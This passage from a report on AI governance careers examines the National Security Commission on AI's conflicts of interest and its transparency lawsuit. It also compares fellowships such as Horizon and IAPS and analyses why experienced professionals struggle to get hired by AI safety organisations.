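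The two networks met again after the commission closed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Schmidt, SCSP, CSET and RAND among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China, and says Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND. Schmidt and Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophe, therefore both funded people who gave the administration overlapping advice.

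### Commercial interests and closed meetings

The commission's critics focused on who was giving the advice. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists commissioners from four companies: Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud; and Andy Jassy, Amazon's incoming chief executive. All four companies sell cloud computing, and the report urged the government to buy and share much more of it. Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11, which cover the Pentagon's AI foundations and a national research infrastructure, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

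Abstaining was right, but it only removes a commissioner from the vote. It doesn't undo two years of discussion, and the case for spending more on AI runs through the whole report. However, Congress would have struggled to find many people in 2019 who had put AI to work in a large organisation and had no stake in the industry. Schmidt and Work presented the business leaders' background as an advantage, writing that they were the most frustrated by the government's slowness because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI.

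Schmidt attracted most of the criticism. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, reports in *Playing Both Sides AI Policy* that his financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues', and that the government withheld all of it. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, describes a request for the commission to help find people in China's AI industry for Schmidt to meet privately, while he was warning Washington about that industry. As a special government employee, he could not use staff time for personal purposes. EPIC also objects that a Schmidt fund pays for SCSP, and that an SCSP blog post dismissed protective AI regulation as "FOMO" and "virtue signaling". Both groups are opponents, but the funding matters for recruitment because an official who moved from the commission to SCSP went from advising the government under Schmidt's chairmanship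 to working for an organisation he finances.

EPIC had already beaten the commission in court. It sued in September 2019 because the commission met in private and had ignored its request for records (EPIC, *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief*, 2019). The government argued that the commission was not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask an agency for its existing records. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December, according to EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019). In June 2020 he ruled that the commission also had to obey a law that makes advisory committees announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), contrasts the first law's coverage of existing documents with the second's coverage of future meetings. The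 two sides settled in July 2021, according to EPIC (2021).

The commission's own account leaves out the lawsuit. In the preface to its final report, the commission called transparency one of its two guiding principles and cited five public meetings streamed online, more than 2,500 pages of released records and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. Those numbers are respectable, but a court had ordered that openness. The commission still deserves some credit for inviting written comments in May 2020, a month before the second ruling. The three AI risk groups made their case in response to that invitation.

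### The biotechnology commission

Congress soon used the same design again in the defence act for fiscal 2022, which created a National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Schmidt was again a commissioner, and the main report, published in April 2025, again combined warnings about China with a request for much more federal money. The new commission was probably stronger because several commissioners, including the chair, Senator Todd Young, were sitting members of Congress who could introduce its recommendations as bills. This repeated the AI commission's way of making law. Finding out whether it also repeated the effect on careers would take the same matching of names, to see where its staff came from and where they went next.

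## Fellowships for mid-career and senior professionals

Congress rarely sets up a commission on AI, and a private organisation can't expect the Air Force to lend it a colonel, so organisations that want experienced people to move into AI governance mostly offer fellowships. A fellowship is a fixed-term position that provides some mix of money, training and contacts. The most limited offer only a title and an occasional meeting, while the most generous pay a former engineer or diplomat a full salary for a year's work in a government office.

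### How the Horizon Fellowship works

Since 2022 the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows in full-time jobs in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, mainly on AI and biotechnology. In 2026 it was training and placing another 35. For the 2027 cohort it added a level for senior people. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces Horizon's call for applications, which sets these terms:

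| Level | Typical full-time experience | Base salary | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Less than 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with extensive leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

Fellows at every level also get $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Some can renew for another term.

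Applicants answer written questions, interview, provide references, and do a short paid work test. The test is especially useful for senior applicants, whose CVs may not show whether they can write a memo themselves. People who run offices often have staff to write their memos, and a fellow may have to write their own.

Training runs from January to March and is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos and analysing policy, and finish with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of specialists. Matching runs through April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most receive several offers, and Horizon says nearly all find a place. The host office then directs the fellow's work while Horizon pays the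 salary. A government watchdog quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* calls this arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon rejects the charge.

Senior fellows should get more responsible jobs, such as leading a stream of work or advising senior decision-makers. But they take the same training as other fellows, which Horizon designed for people who know a technology and want to learn policy. Applicants don't need policy experience, but competitive ones can show expertise in AI, biotechnology or another technology. A former chief engineer at a chip company would gain the policy knowledge she lacks. A former ambassador would first have to show that he knows AI, though Horizon accepts deep self-study, and would then spend part of the winter learning how the federal government works. The senior level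 therefore seems to suit technical leaders better than most retired officials, officers and diplomats.

It is also slow. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November, and most fellows will start work in the summer of 2027, about ten months after applying. No senior fellow has started yet. The wait matters more if AI timelines are short. If transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year and the median is one year away, there is a 44% chance that it arrives during the wait. With a 12-year median, the chance is about 5%.

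The ambassador might do better in Horizon's Career Accelerator, a virtual programme that runs from September to May. According to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), it suits experienced policy professionals newly interested in AI, as well as mid-career people who need money and contacts for a transition of 3 to 12 months. Participants get help with their job search, but the programme doesn't include a job.

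### The Rapid Response Fellowship

In June 2026, weeks after the White House gave agencies many new AI security tasks, Horizon launched a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) reproduces the call for applications. The fellowship is for people who can contribute to an executive-branch office "from day one", so it omits the months of training, and placements start as soon as possible. Horizon encourages people with government experience to apply. The expertise it wants includes intelligence analysis, national security policy and US-China relations, as well as building and testing AI systems.

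Ordinary fellows in Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship typically have two to six or more years of experience and earn between $170,000 and a little over $200,000. Senior fellows typically have 10 to 15 or more years and start at $250,000, which is $60,000 above the minimum for senior fellows in Horizon's main programme. The fellowships last a year, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026). Horizon probably has to pay this much because people who can both secure an AI system and brief a cabinet secretary have other well-paid options. It expected to consider most applicants for the ordinary track, so the senior group may be very small.

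How soon a fellow can start work depends heavily on security clearances. Horizon warns that intelligence agencies generally require a high-level clearance, often with a polygraph test, and that getting one can take a year or more. A fellow without one could spend the whole fellowship waiting. A retired intelligence officer with an active clearance could start long before a better-qualified engineer without one. The engineer could start sooner at offices that do some unclassified work, such as the Energy Department, parts of the Treasury and the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models.

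Applications closed on 22 July, but there seems to be no public report that any Rapid Response fellow has started. Some may have, since agencies seldom announce a single adviser's arrival. But Horizon told readers in June that the next six months, to December 2026, might be among the best times to enter public service. If most fellows are still waiting, the programme is only a few months faster than Horizon's main fellowship.

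A fellow who does arrive may find an agency short of staff and stable leadership. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for example, has a leading role in designing the government's classified test of AI hacking abilities. By June it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. A senior fellow could do a great deal there but might struggle to find anyone with the authority to approve the work.

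The office's role could also disappear. TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* tried something similar under President Biden, offering specialists to agencies that had new duties under his 2023 executive order on AI. The fellowship is now closed, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rapid Response fellows will also largely carry out tasks set by an executive order, though one from a different president. Horizon says it can't predict which agencies will lead on AI security.

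### Three months at a think tank

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asks for much less time. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lasts three months and pays senior fellows $24,000, plus $3,000 if they work from Washington or London. Other fellows receive $18,000. Everyone spends the first two weeks in Washington, meeting people in the field and learning about AI systems and current policy problems, and then works with a mentor for ten weeks. IAPS planned to take up to 45 fellows.

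Fellows on the research track answer a question in writing, while those on the applied track might organise a workshop, help to assess grant applications or work on a policy memo. IAPS suggests the applied track for people from government and other neighbouring fields who want to use their existing skills to gain experience of AI policy. Yvette Bourcicot, the former senior Army official, spent part of her fellowship helping to implement state AI safety laws. She also brought together senior people to work on ways to verify AI agreements, a group that a recent graduate would have struggled to convene.

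A mentor may well be younger than the fellow, but this needn't be a problem, because the mentor's role is to provide context on the field. An arms-control veteran could work with Mauricio Baker, who has studied what people who design AI agreements can learn from nuclear inspections. IAPS does not expect technical expertise, but it tests applicants for fluency in the AI topics it covers, so they need some context on the field before they arrive.

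The IAPS list of 2026 fellows has 28 names, and ten of them are senior. Sorted by main career, the ten are:

| Main career | Number | Senior fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, aid and international organisations | 4 | Duff, Kempkey, Parker, Ramos Patino |
| Armed forces and defence departments | 3 | Bourcicot, Cutright, Garcia |
| Other civil service | 1 | Carroll |
| Elected politics | 1 | Marquardt |
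| University teaching and research | 1 | Greer |

Some people on the list could go in more than one row. Kristina Kempkey has worked for the US aid agency, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and Ben Carroll worked in Britain's Ministry of Defence before he moved to AI regulation. Nobody on the list made a career mainly in intelligence, arms control or legal practice, though Bourcicot has a law degree and represented the United States in weapons negotiations at the United Nations. This could be chance, since the list has only ten people, and former intelligence officers may be less willing to appear on a public list.

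All ten biographies mention some work on AI. Gabriela Ramos Patino led the negotiation of a UNESCO agreement on AI ethics that 194 countries adopted. Michelle Parker, a former US Foreign Service officer, directs AI for a network of more than 60 humanitarian organisations. At least four of the ten had held or were holding another AI-related fellowship. Kempkey's biography lists research at MATS and two other programmes, and fellowships at three security institutions. IAPS may be helping these people to specialise, or giving them time to write, but most of them had already started working on AI before the fellowship.

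The low stipend also limits who can attend. It pays $24,000 for three months, equivalent to $96,000 a year, which is about half of what a senior Horizon fellow earns. Several of the ten appear to have kept other posts. Nico Marquardt, for example, is still in German politics, and Robert Greer is a professor. IAPS allows part-time work only for exceptional candidates. Anyone who had to resign from a senior job to attend would take a considerable risk for three months' work, although IAPS sometimes gives extra money to help with the move afterwards.

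The senior fellows share the programme with people much earlier in their careers. In 2026 the other 18 participants included several doctoral students and a second-year undergraduate. In those first two weeks, a student can learn a lot from a retired lieutenant colonel who taught ethics at West Point, and may in turn explain how a language model works. Mixing the two groups is an inexpensive way to provide some of the mentoring the field lacks.

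### Learning without leaving a job

Many senior people will not leave their jobs for a fellowship. A US military officer with 17 years of service, for example, would lose a pension by resigning before reaching 20 years. Two American programmes train such people in AI while they keep their jobs.

IST launched the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator with a $400,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York (IST, 2026). It is for people who work on nuclear weapons policy, typically with at least 7 to 10 years of experience. Members spend five days in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they watch demonstrations of AI systems and meet people who build them. Afterwards they attend monthly online seminars and work in small groups on practical problems such as early warning, verification and crisis communication. The programme runs from March to December 2026.

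IST's first listed criterion for choosing members is how close an applicant's job is to decision-making. *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) names the 26 members IST chose from over 100 applicants. Fourteen work directly for the US government, eight of them for the armed forces or the Pentagon and six for the departments of Energy, State and Homeland Security. Another six work at nuclear weapons laboratories, a weapons plant or a research institute that serves the Pentagon. The remaining six are at NATO, the United Nations, a university and three nonprofits. Members' jobs include briefing senior generals on nuclear options, evaluating missile crews and managing the secure lines that the State Department uses to communicate with other nuclear powers.

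This is recruitment only in a loose sense, since nobody changes jobs. The theory is that an officer on the Joint Staff who understands AI can do more good there than at a think tank. The training is also cheap, at about $15,400 in grant money per nuclear specialist. A senior Horizon fellow costs at least $210,000 a year in salary and stipends, not counting Horizon's own expenses.

Which is better value for money depends on the problem. If an office has nobody to design a test of AI models, 13 people with a week's training won't fill the gap. But if the danger is that a commander trusts an AI warning system too much, 13 people who have seen such systems fail, spread across the offices that would buy or use one, may help more. The programme also covers only nuclear policy, and most of its subjects concern weapons that people control, so a member could complete it without forming a view on whether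 AI systems in general might escape human control.

The Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, covers that question more directly in a fellowship it runs with the Future of Life Institute. MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship* reproduces the call for the first group, which ran from November 2025 to July 2026. Fellows attended six 90-minute sessions, half of them online, with readings and guest speakers. They also did one scenario exercise before the course and another after it, so the organisers could ask the same questions at both to see what fellows had learned. The programme ended with a day of matrix games on crises involving superintelligence and military AI. Matrix games are a kind of wargame in which players argue about what their moves would achieve.

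The fellowship was for US citizens with roughly ten or more years of experience in fields such as diplomacy, defence, law or congressional work. Knowledge of AI was "useful but not a prerequisite", although, according to the same call, the ideal candidate already had a good grasp of the main companies and the state of the technology. The six sessions totalled nine hours, which is enough time to learn the main arguments and meet people who can answer questions later, but not enough to learn to judge a safety report.

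### Fellows as advisers

The Frontier Security Institute uses the word "fellow" differently, for people who advise on its reports, wargames and briefings for Pentagon programme offices, congressional staff and intelligence agencies. It appointed 14 of them in July 2026. The institute is part of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Its announcement includes nothing about salary, hours or training.

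Few AI organisations could afford to employ this group. James Olson was a CIA analyst for 34 years. Alexander Rubin led the agency's analysis of Chinese technology, and Gabriella Carney led export-control policy on chips and AI at the Commerce Department. Nicholas Wissel commanded a Navy destroyer, and E. D. McGrady designs wargames. Dennis Murphy is less experienced and is still finishing a doctorate.

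An institute that wants to know whether a programme office would read a report on stolen model weights can ask Wissel or Carney, who have inside knowledge of such offices. The adviser keeps their other work, risks very little, and could find out whether they like the subject before committing to it full-time. The weakness of an affiliation is that it can involve almost any amount of work. Some advisers will rewrite a whole wargame, while others will lend their name and attend one dinner a year. The easiest way to tell who is contributing will be to check whose names are on the institute's reports a year from now.

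The announcement also presents AI mainly as an opportunity. Isaac Harris, the institute's executive director, says that frontier AI gives national security "an extraordinary advantage" and that the fellows can help the government seize it. A former CIA analyst could accept this appointment without being worried about human extinction. That makes it easier to recruit well-known people, although it also makes their advice difficult to predict.

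### How the designs compare

The main difference between these programmes is how much they ask an experienced person to give up:

| Programme | Typical experience | Time | Money for the fellow | Current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, senior level | 12+ years | 12 months full-time, may renew | $190,000+ and stipends | Leaves it |
| AI Rapid Response, senior track | 10–15+ years | 12 months full-time | $250,000+ and a stipend | Leaves it |
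| IAPS, senior fellow | No set number | 3 months, usually full-time | $24,000–27,000 | Pauses or leaves it |
| Council on Strategic Risks and Future of Life Institute | 10+ years | 7 months, a few days in all | None mentioned | Keeps it |
| IST accelerator | 7–10+ years | 10 months, with one full week | Free week in California | Keeps it |
| Frontier Security Institute | No set number | About a year, as an adviser | None mentioned | Keeps it |

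Only the two Horizon programmes put senior people into government jobs, and neither has publicly reported placing one. Senior fellows' other work so far has been shorter, part-time or advisory. Retired people may be more able to take such work than mid-career professionals, because they have already left their jobs and often have a pension. A modest stipend and an interesting project could be enough for them.

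The programmes would work well in sequence. Someone could take the nine hours of classes while still at the State Department, then spend three months at IAPS to find out whether they are good at the work before applying for a full-time placement. Some people have already done more than one programme. Calvin Duff, the British diplomat, went from a GovAI fellowship to IAPS. Ulysse Richard, who works on disarmament at the United Nations, was an IAPS fellow in 2024 and joined the IST accelerator in 2026.

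Richard was still completing a master's degree during his IAPS fellowship, so the accelerator's threshold of 7 to 10 years is evidently flexible. His case also shows that adding up the programmes' cohorts would count some people twice. A large number of applicants doesn't necessarily mean that many senior people want to move. The Federation of American Scientists' fellowship drew over 3,700 applicants, but it serves early- and mid-career people.

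### What the outcome figures measure

Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles after their fellowship. Applicants can take this impressive rate as evidence that the fellowship is likely to lead to a job in the field, but funders can't tell from it how many alumni work in policy because of Horizon.

Horizon's placement rate of over 90% doesn't by itself show how much the fellowship helps people find policy jobs. Horizon selects people who want a policy career and do well in interviews, work tests and reference checks, and employers in Washington look for much the same things. If 70% of equally strong applicants would have found policy jobs on their own, the fellowship raised the share by about 20 percentage points. If only 20% would have, it raised the share by about 70 points.

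The figure also depends on what counts as success. In the call for its 2026 cohort, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that 100% of alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service jobs or to graduate programmes. A year later it left out graduate programmes and reported over 90%. Neither figure shows how many alumni were still in government two years later, or how many work on AI, since Horizon also places people in biotechnology.

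A count of alumni in policy jobs can be misleading because it includes people who already had those jobs before the fellowship. IAPS published what each of the 12 fellows in its first cohort, in 2024, planned to do next. Seven had found new work, nearly all of it on AI policy, one still planned to look for a job, and four mainly carried on with what they had been doing. Christopher Covino, for instance, was an adviser at CISA before the fellowship and stayed there, adding a part-time role at IAPS.

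The same list contains better evidence that fellowships can work. Three of the seven joined The Future Society, a nonprofit where they had done their fellowship projects. The organisation had watched them work for three months, and an employer learns far more from that than from an interview. They might have got AI jobs elsewhere without the fellowship, but probably not those jobs that autumn. It is less clear that this would work for senior people, because a small nonprofit can afford another analyst more easily than a former Army official. Christian Chung, who had spent over a decade as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government, planned to continue his doctorate and take another fellowship, at RAND.

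More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks. They may have done so because their projects were going well or because they had nothing else lined up, and IAPS could ask them why.

Horizon's record is even weaker evidence about its new senior level. Its alumni come from cohorts that had no such level, and *Applications are now open for the 2025 Horizon Fellowship cohort* listed entry-level and mid-career roles. A full-time policy job is a career change for a 26-year-old engineer, but it would not be a sign of success for a former deputy assistant secretary who has held policy jobs for twenty years. Better measures for her are whether she works on AI, has enough authority to change a decision, and gives good advice. For a senior engineer from industry, the measure is whether he stays in government once his salary falls from $190,000 or more to what the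 agency can pay.

The best way to measure the effect of fellowships would be to award some places by lottery. Selectors can usually identify the strongest and weakest applicants, but often can't separate those in the middle. Horizon could draw lots among these applicants and, two or three years later, compare the careers of those who got a place with the careers of those who didn't. If fellowships raised the share of people working on AI policy from 60% to 90%, a study would need about 32 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the increase was from 75% to 90%, the study would need about 100 in each group.

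Horizon's 2026 cohort has 35 people, and its senior level will probably have far fewer, so Horizon would have to pool several years of data or work with IAPS and others to get a large enough sample. By the time the results arrived, the programmes and the job market might have changed. An easier method is to follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place and compare them with those who narrowly got one. The two groups would differ slightly in quality, but comparing them would still be much better than having no comparison. Comparing fellows with people who turned down an offer would be worse, because the best reason to turn one down is a better job.

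Horizon could also evaluate the Rapid Response Fellowship by its effect on host offices instead of on fellows' careers. The fellowship's purpose is to get urgent work done, and a senior fellow who goes home after a successful year has served that purpose even if they never work on AI again. If more offices request a fellow than can have one, Horizon could compare how quickly the offices with and without fellows finish the tasks in the June 2026 directives. The offices would be few and very different from one another, so Horizon would also have to ask each fellow's supervisor what would have happened without the fellow.

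## Why experienced applicants are often turned down

Experienced people can also skip the fellowships and apply directly for jobs, but employers who say they are short of senior staff often reject them early. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys in which AI safety organisations said they struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), a web page with no named author, covers the 69 jobs that eight such organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title, and only 6% were open to people early in their careers.

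Ordinary competition explains some of the rejections. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance. But competition can't explain why senior posts stay empty for months. In February 2026 Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, gave two reasons in a reply to the forum post *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. Applicants with excellent credentials often lack the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires, and an organisation that needs more people may not have enough managers to take them on.

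### Skills without field context

Gergő Gáspár, who blogs about building the AI safety field, has talked to dozens of experienced professionals at effective altruism conferences. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (2025), he says they tend to take an introductory course, decide to change careers, apply for very selective jobs and get rejected early without learning why. Sometimes the jobs are more junior than ones they have held. One person applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and was rejected in the first round. This person told Gáspár "Oh, I get it now" after attending a conference.

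Gáspár argues that these applicants are turned down because they lack context about the field, even though they have the skills. He lists many things this context covers, including the history of effective altruism and why some AI safety groups now want to keep their distance from it. A retired colonel, for example, may have thought hard about how quickly a rival could gain a decisive advantage but never have heard the term "takeoff speed".

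David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, replied to Gáspár that he wouldn't hold this against anyone. He wants recruits to understand that AI could develop very fast and to take the risk seriously, and he cares less about which words they use. Other interviewers may be less careful and judge applicants by their vocabulary, because it is much quicker to check than their understanding.

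Employers also look for people who share their views. Gáspár says managers ask themselves whether a candidate worries about catastrophic risks, has thought about timelines, and would need a lot of persuading about strategy. For senior jobs that need context, he expects them to prefer a less experienced person with that context to a veteran without it. The veteran will often be older than the manager, and managers expect older people to be harder to persuade, which Gáspár thinks is probably true on average.

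This is his interpretation of managers' motives, and he gives no figures for it. However, 80,000 Hours similarly reports that many organisations have trained and promoted junior staff instead of hiring senior people from outside. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person had the same strategic judgement as the organisation's leaders.

Gáspár thinks context matters most for big-picture policy and strategy research, middle and upper management, theoretical safety research, raising money from donors within the field, and recruiting people into it. He thinks it matters less for empirical technical research, communications, operations, and niches such as information security and the governance of AI chips. A former export-control lawyer should therefore find it easier to get a job working on chip rules than a job advising a nonprofit's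 director on what to campaign for. 80,000 Hours disagrees about senior operations jobs, because a chief operating officer helps to set strategy, but it thinks context matters less in well-defined jobs such as building IT systems.

Courses can supply some of this context. BlueDot, a nonprofit that trains people for the field, offers a free 30-hour course. When 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how applicants should prepare, BlueDot's courses ranked first. But Tom Rowlands, an Open Philanthropy employee writing in a personal capacity, warned that a financier who wants to make grants may also need to know the strengths and weaknesses of competing strategies, which can take much longer to learn.

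### Jobs that nobody advertises

Applicants who rely on job boards may never see most of the senior jobs. Gáspár guesses that organisations fill 30–50% of paid jobs in the field without an open application round. Instead, they ask trusted contacts for names, hire a volunteer, or give a small contract to someone they met at a conference. Barnes, replying to him, estimated that more than 80% of senior hires are made without a public advert, compared with about 20% of junior ones. These are personal estimates, not based on any count. The two estimates are compatible if senior people make up between about a sixth and a half of all hires.

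Employers have practical reasons to avoid open hiring rounds, which can involve several interviews, paid tests and a trial lasting days. They also trust people they know. MATS Research found that the strongest signal was having worked with a candidate, or an endorsement from a colleague whose judgement the employer knew how to weigh. Its interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. A general's reference for a colonel probably carries little weight either. Chatbots have made it harder for applicants the employer doesn't know, because a well-written application no longer shows that the applicant can think clearly.

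Senior people in other professions are used to getting jobs through their contacts. Recruiters and former colleagues approach them, and they rarely fill in a form alongside hundreds of other applicants. AI governance also hires through contacts, but theirs are often in the wrong field. A retired ambassador may know many people at the State Department but nobody who could recommend her to a small AI nonprofit.

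Even employers who want to hire outsiders struggle to describe them in a job advert. Ben West, who hires generalists, described this problem in a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026). Putting "senior" in a job title discourages talented young people, who take it to mean years of experience, when West means skill. Asking for experience in the same job excludes too many people. Referrals from trusted colleagues work well, but they keep West from hiring outside a familiar circle.

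### What the interview studies found

Researchers examined the problem from both sides in two rounds of interviews in 2026. The first was the small study in which several participants suggested that senior people could catch up within weeks. The same researchers then conducted 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven with leaders of organisations and people who match candidates to jobs.

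In the first round, a personal connection was the most reliable way into operations and management jobs. In the second, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of tests, for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals eventually felt they could no longer invest in the move.

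Five interviewees on the hiring side described values questions that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as attendance at its events. Three organisations struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field. Some experienced applicants were interviewed by people who were early in their own careers or relied heavily on questions written by AI. In a comment on the study, a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said they had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The specialist objected that public health officials constantly have to act on poor information with too few resources, conditions that also apply in AI governance.

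Employers have some reason to be cautious. One organisation found that applicants with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled.

The study probably overstates how often experienced people fail to find jobs. The researchers had their own bias, most of the professionals came forward because of the first article, and the analysis did not separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. The details about screening are more credible because some come from people who do the screening.

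BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports on conversations with hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers wanted people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently, but they didn't require years of experience in the field. BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context, and advertises its own course as the solution. Its conclusion agrees with those of Gáspár and 80,000 Hours. However, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours both help people gain context, so they may notice that barrier more readily than ones they can't remove, such as a shortage of managers.

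### How far this applies to policy jobs

Most of this evidence is about AI safety organisations in general, and much of it is about managers and operations staff. Policy employers seem to want backgrounds closer to those of experienced professionals. BlueDot's composite example of a good policy lead has worked directly with government, has a strong network there and can turn technical research into clear memos. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of adverts on 80,000 Hours' job board, found that leadership jobs mostly called for management skills combined with operations, strategy or policy skills, and that research and technical skills were not very important.

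The amount of context a policy job requires also depends on the employer. 80,000 Hours contrasts MIRI, a research institute whose detailed worldview affects all its work, with CSET, a Washington think tank with less of a house view. A former diplomat who doubts that superintelligence is near could do well at CSET but would probably spend many meetings at MIRI arguing about it. In government, citizenship and security clearances are bigger obstacles, and an official hiring for an export-control office has little reason to ask about effective altruism. Gáspár's explanation therefore fits best at nonprofits founded to reduce extreme risks, especially for jobs that involve deciding what to ask governments for. The most direct test would be to interview former officials whom such nonprofits rejected, but nobody seems to have done this.

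### Whether employers should require context

80,000 Hours makes a good case for requiring context in senior jobs. A team that believes humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary nonprofit. Its senior staff, sometimes standing in for the director, have to decide which partners to work with, how to raise funds and how much public criticism to risk.

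Suppose an AI governance team sends a former congressional staffer to negotiate over a bill on AI testing. She might give up a clause covering models that companies use only internally in exchange for stronger consumer protections, reasoning that the public will never see those models. This is a good deal by the standards of her old job, but if her employer is mainly worried about AI systems that do AI research inside companies, she has given up the most important part of the bill.

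A demanding process may also select for commitment. A commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post about recruiting mid-career people, thinks the field underrates this benefit but accepts that family duties can stop even very committed people.

The main objection is that these filters favour people who resemble the existing staff. In another reply to Gáspár, Geoffrey Miller wrote that many young people in effective altruism assume older ones are closed-minded and hard to work with. He also thinks that showing "value alignment" in practice includes signalling left-leaning politics, atheism and globalism, which have no logical connection to AI safety. Patrick Gruban works for Successif, which helps mid-career and senior professionals move into AI risk work. He had just turned 50 and said he couldn't relate to the complaint about age. He agreed that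 effective altruists lean left, but thought this was less true of AI safety nonprofits than of other nonprofits. He also conceded that some organisations end up hiring people very similar to their founders.

These are two people's impressions, and a survey of staff ages and politics would be more informative. If Miller is right about politics, the problem is worse for policy work than for technical research, because an organisation with no conservatives will find it harder to get a Republican administration to listen.

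Employers may also worry too much about hiring the wrong person and too little about leaving a post empty. Some professionals in the second round of interviews said that organisations explicitly preferred a vacancy to a risky hire. If an organisation thinks it has three years to influence events and leaves a senior post empty for eight months, nobody does that job for more than a fifth of the time.

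The best compromise is probably to require context for jobs that set goals and relax the requirement for jobs that pursue goals someone else has set. Employers could also test context more fairly by giving every finalist the same twenty pages on the organisation's strategy and asking for a written criticism, which would show how quickly a newcomer learns and whether they understand the ideas.

### What organisations have tried

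Short contracts are the simplest way to employ an experienced professional who lacks context. LeahC, a commenter on Gáspár's post, connects organisations working on policy with lobbyists who have 20 to 40 or more years of experience. The client decides what to lobby for, so the lobbyist doesn't need a view on which AI risks matter most, and neither side has to continue after the project ends. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that organisations underuse contracting and consulting. LeahC gives no figures on how many contracts succeeded or led to permanent jobs.

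Volunteering is a riskier way to get the same experience. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent much of six months on unpaid projects for two AI safety organisations. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract. A former official with a family to support might have given up sooner.

Gáspár suggests that experienced newcomers team up with young people who know the field but couldn't raise money for an ambitious project alone. The young people could provide the context the newcomers lack. The closest example he knew of was Agile for Good, which connects younger people in the field with experienced consultants.

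*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests inviting accomplished people to a weekend workshop, helping those who want to change careers get grants, and matching them with advisers or a co-founder who shares the field's aims. The model is Praxis, a two-day event whose organisers used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade. The organisers are now helping interested participants with applications, but the post doesn't include hiring results. Organisers would find it harder to select former officials this way because work on interagency committees doesn't produce public results.

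Advisory roles, such as those at the Frontier Security Institute, let an organisation use a veteran's knowledge without giving them control of its strategy. Veterans can also get help from career advisers. Successif's advisers usually talk to each client several times over a few months about what to learn and when to apply. Gruban says some clients doubt themselves so much that they keep studying when they should be doing something else.

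If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, the 499 who don't get it spend a total of 1,996 hours on their applications. One interviewee suggested that AI organisations share a test for experienced applicants, modelled on the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. The fellowship gave graduates a single assessment that every federal agency recognised.

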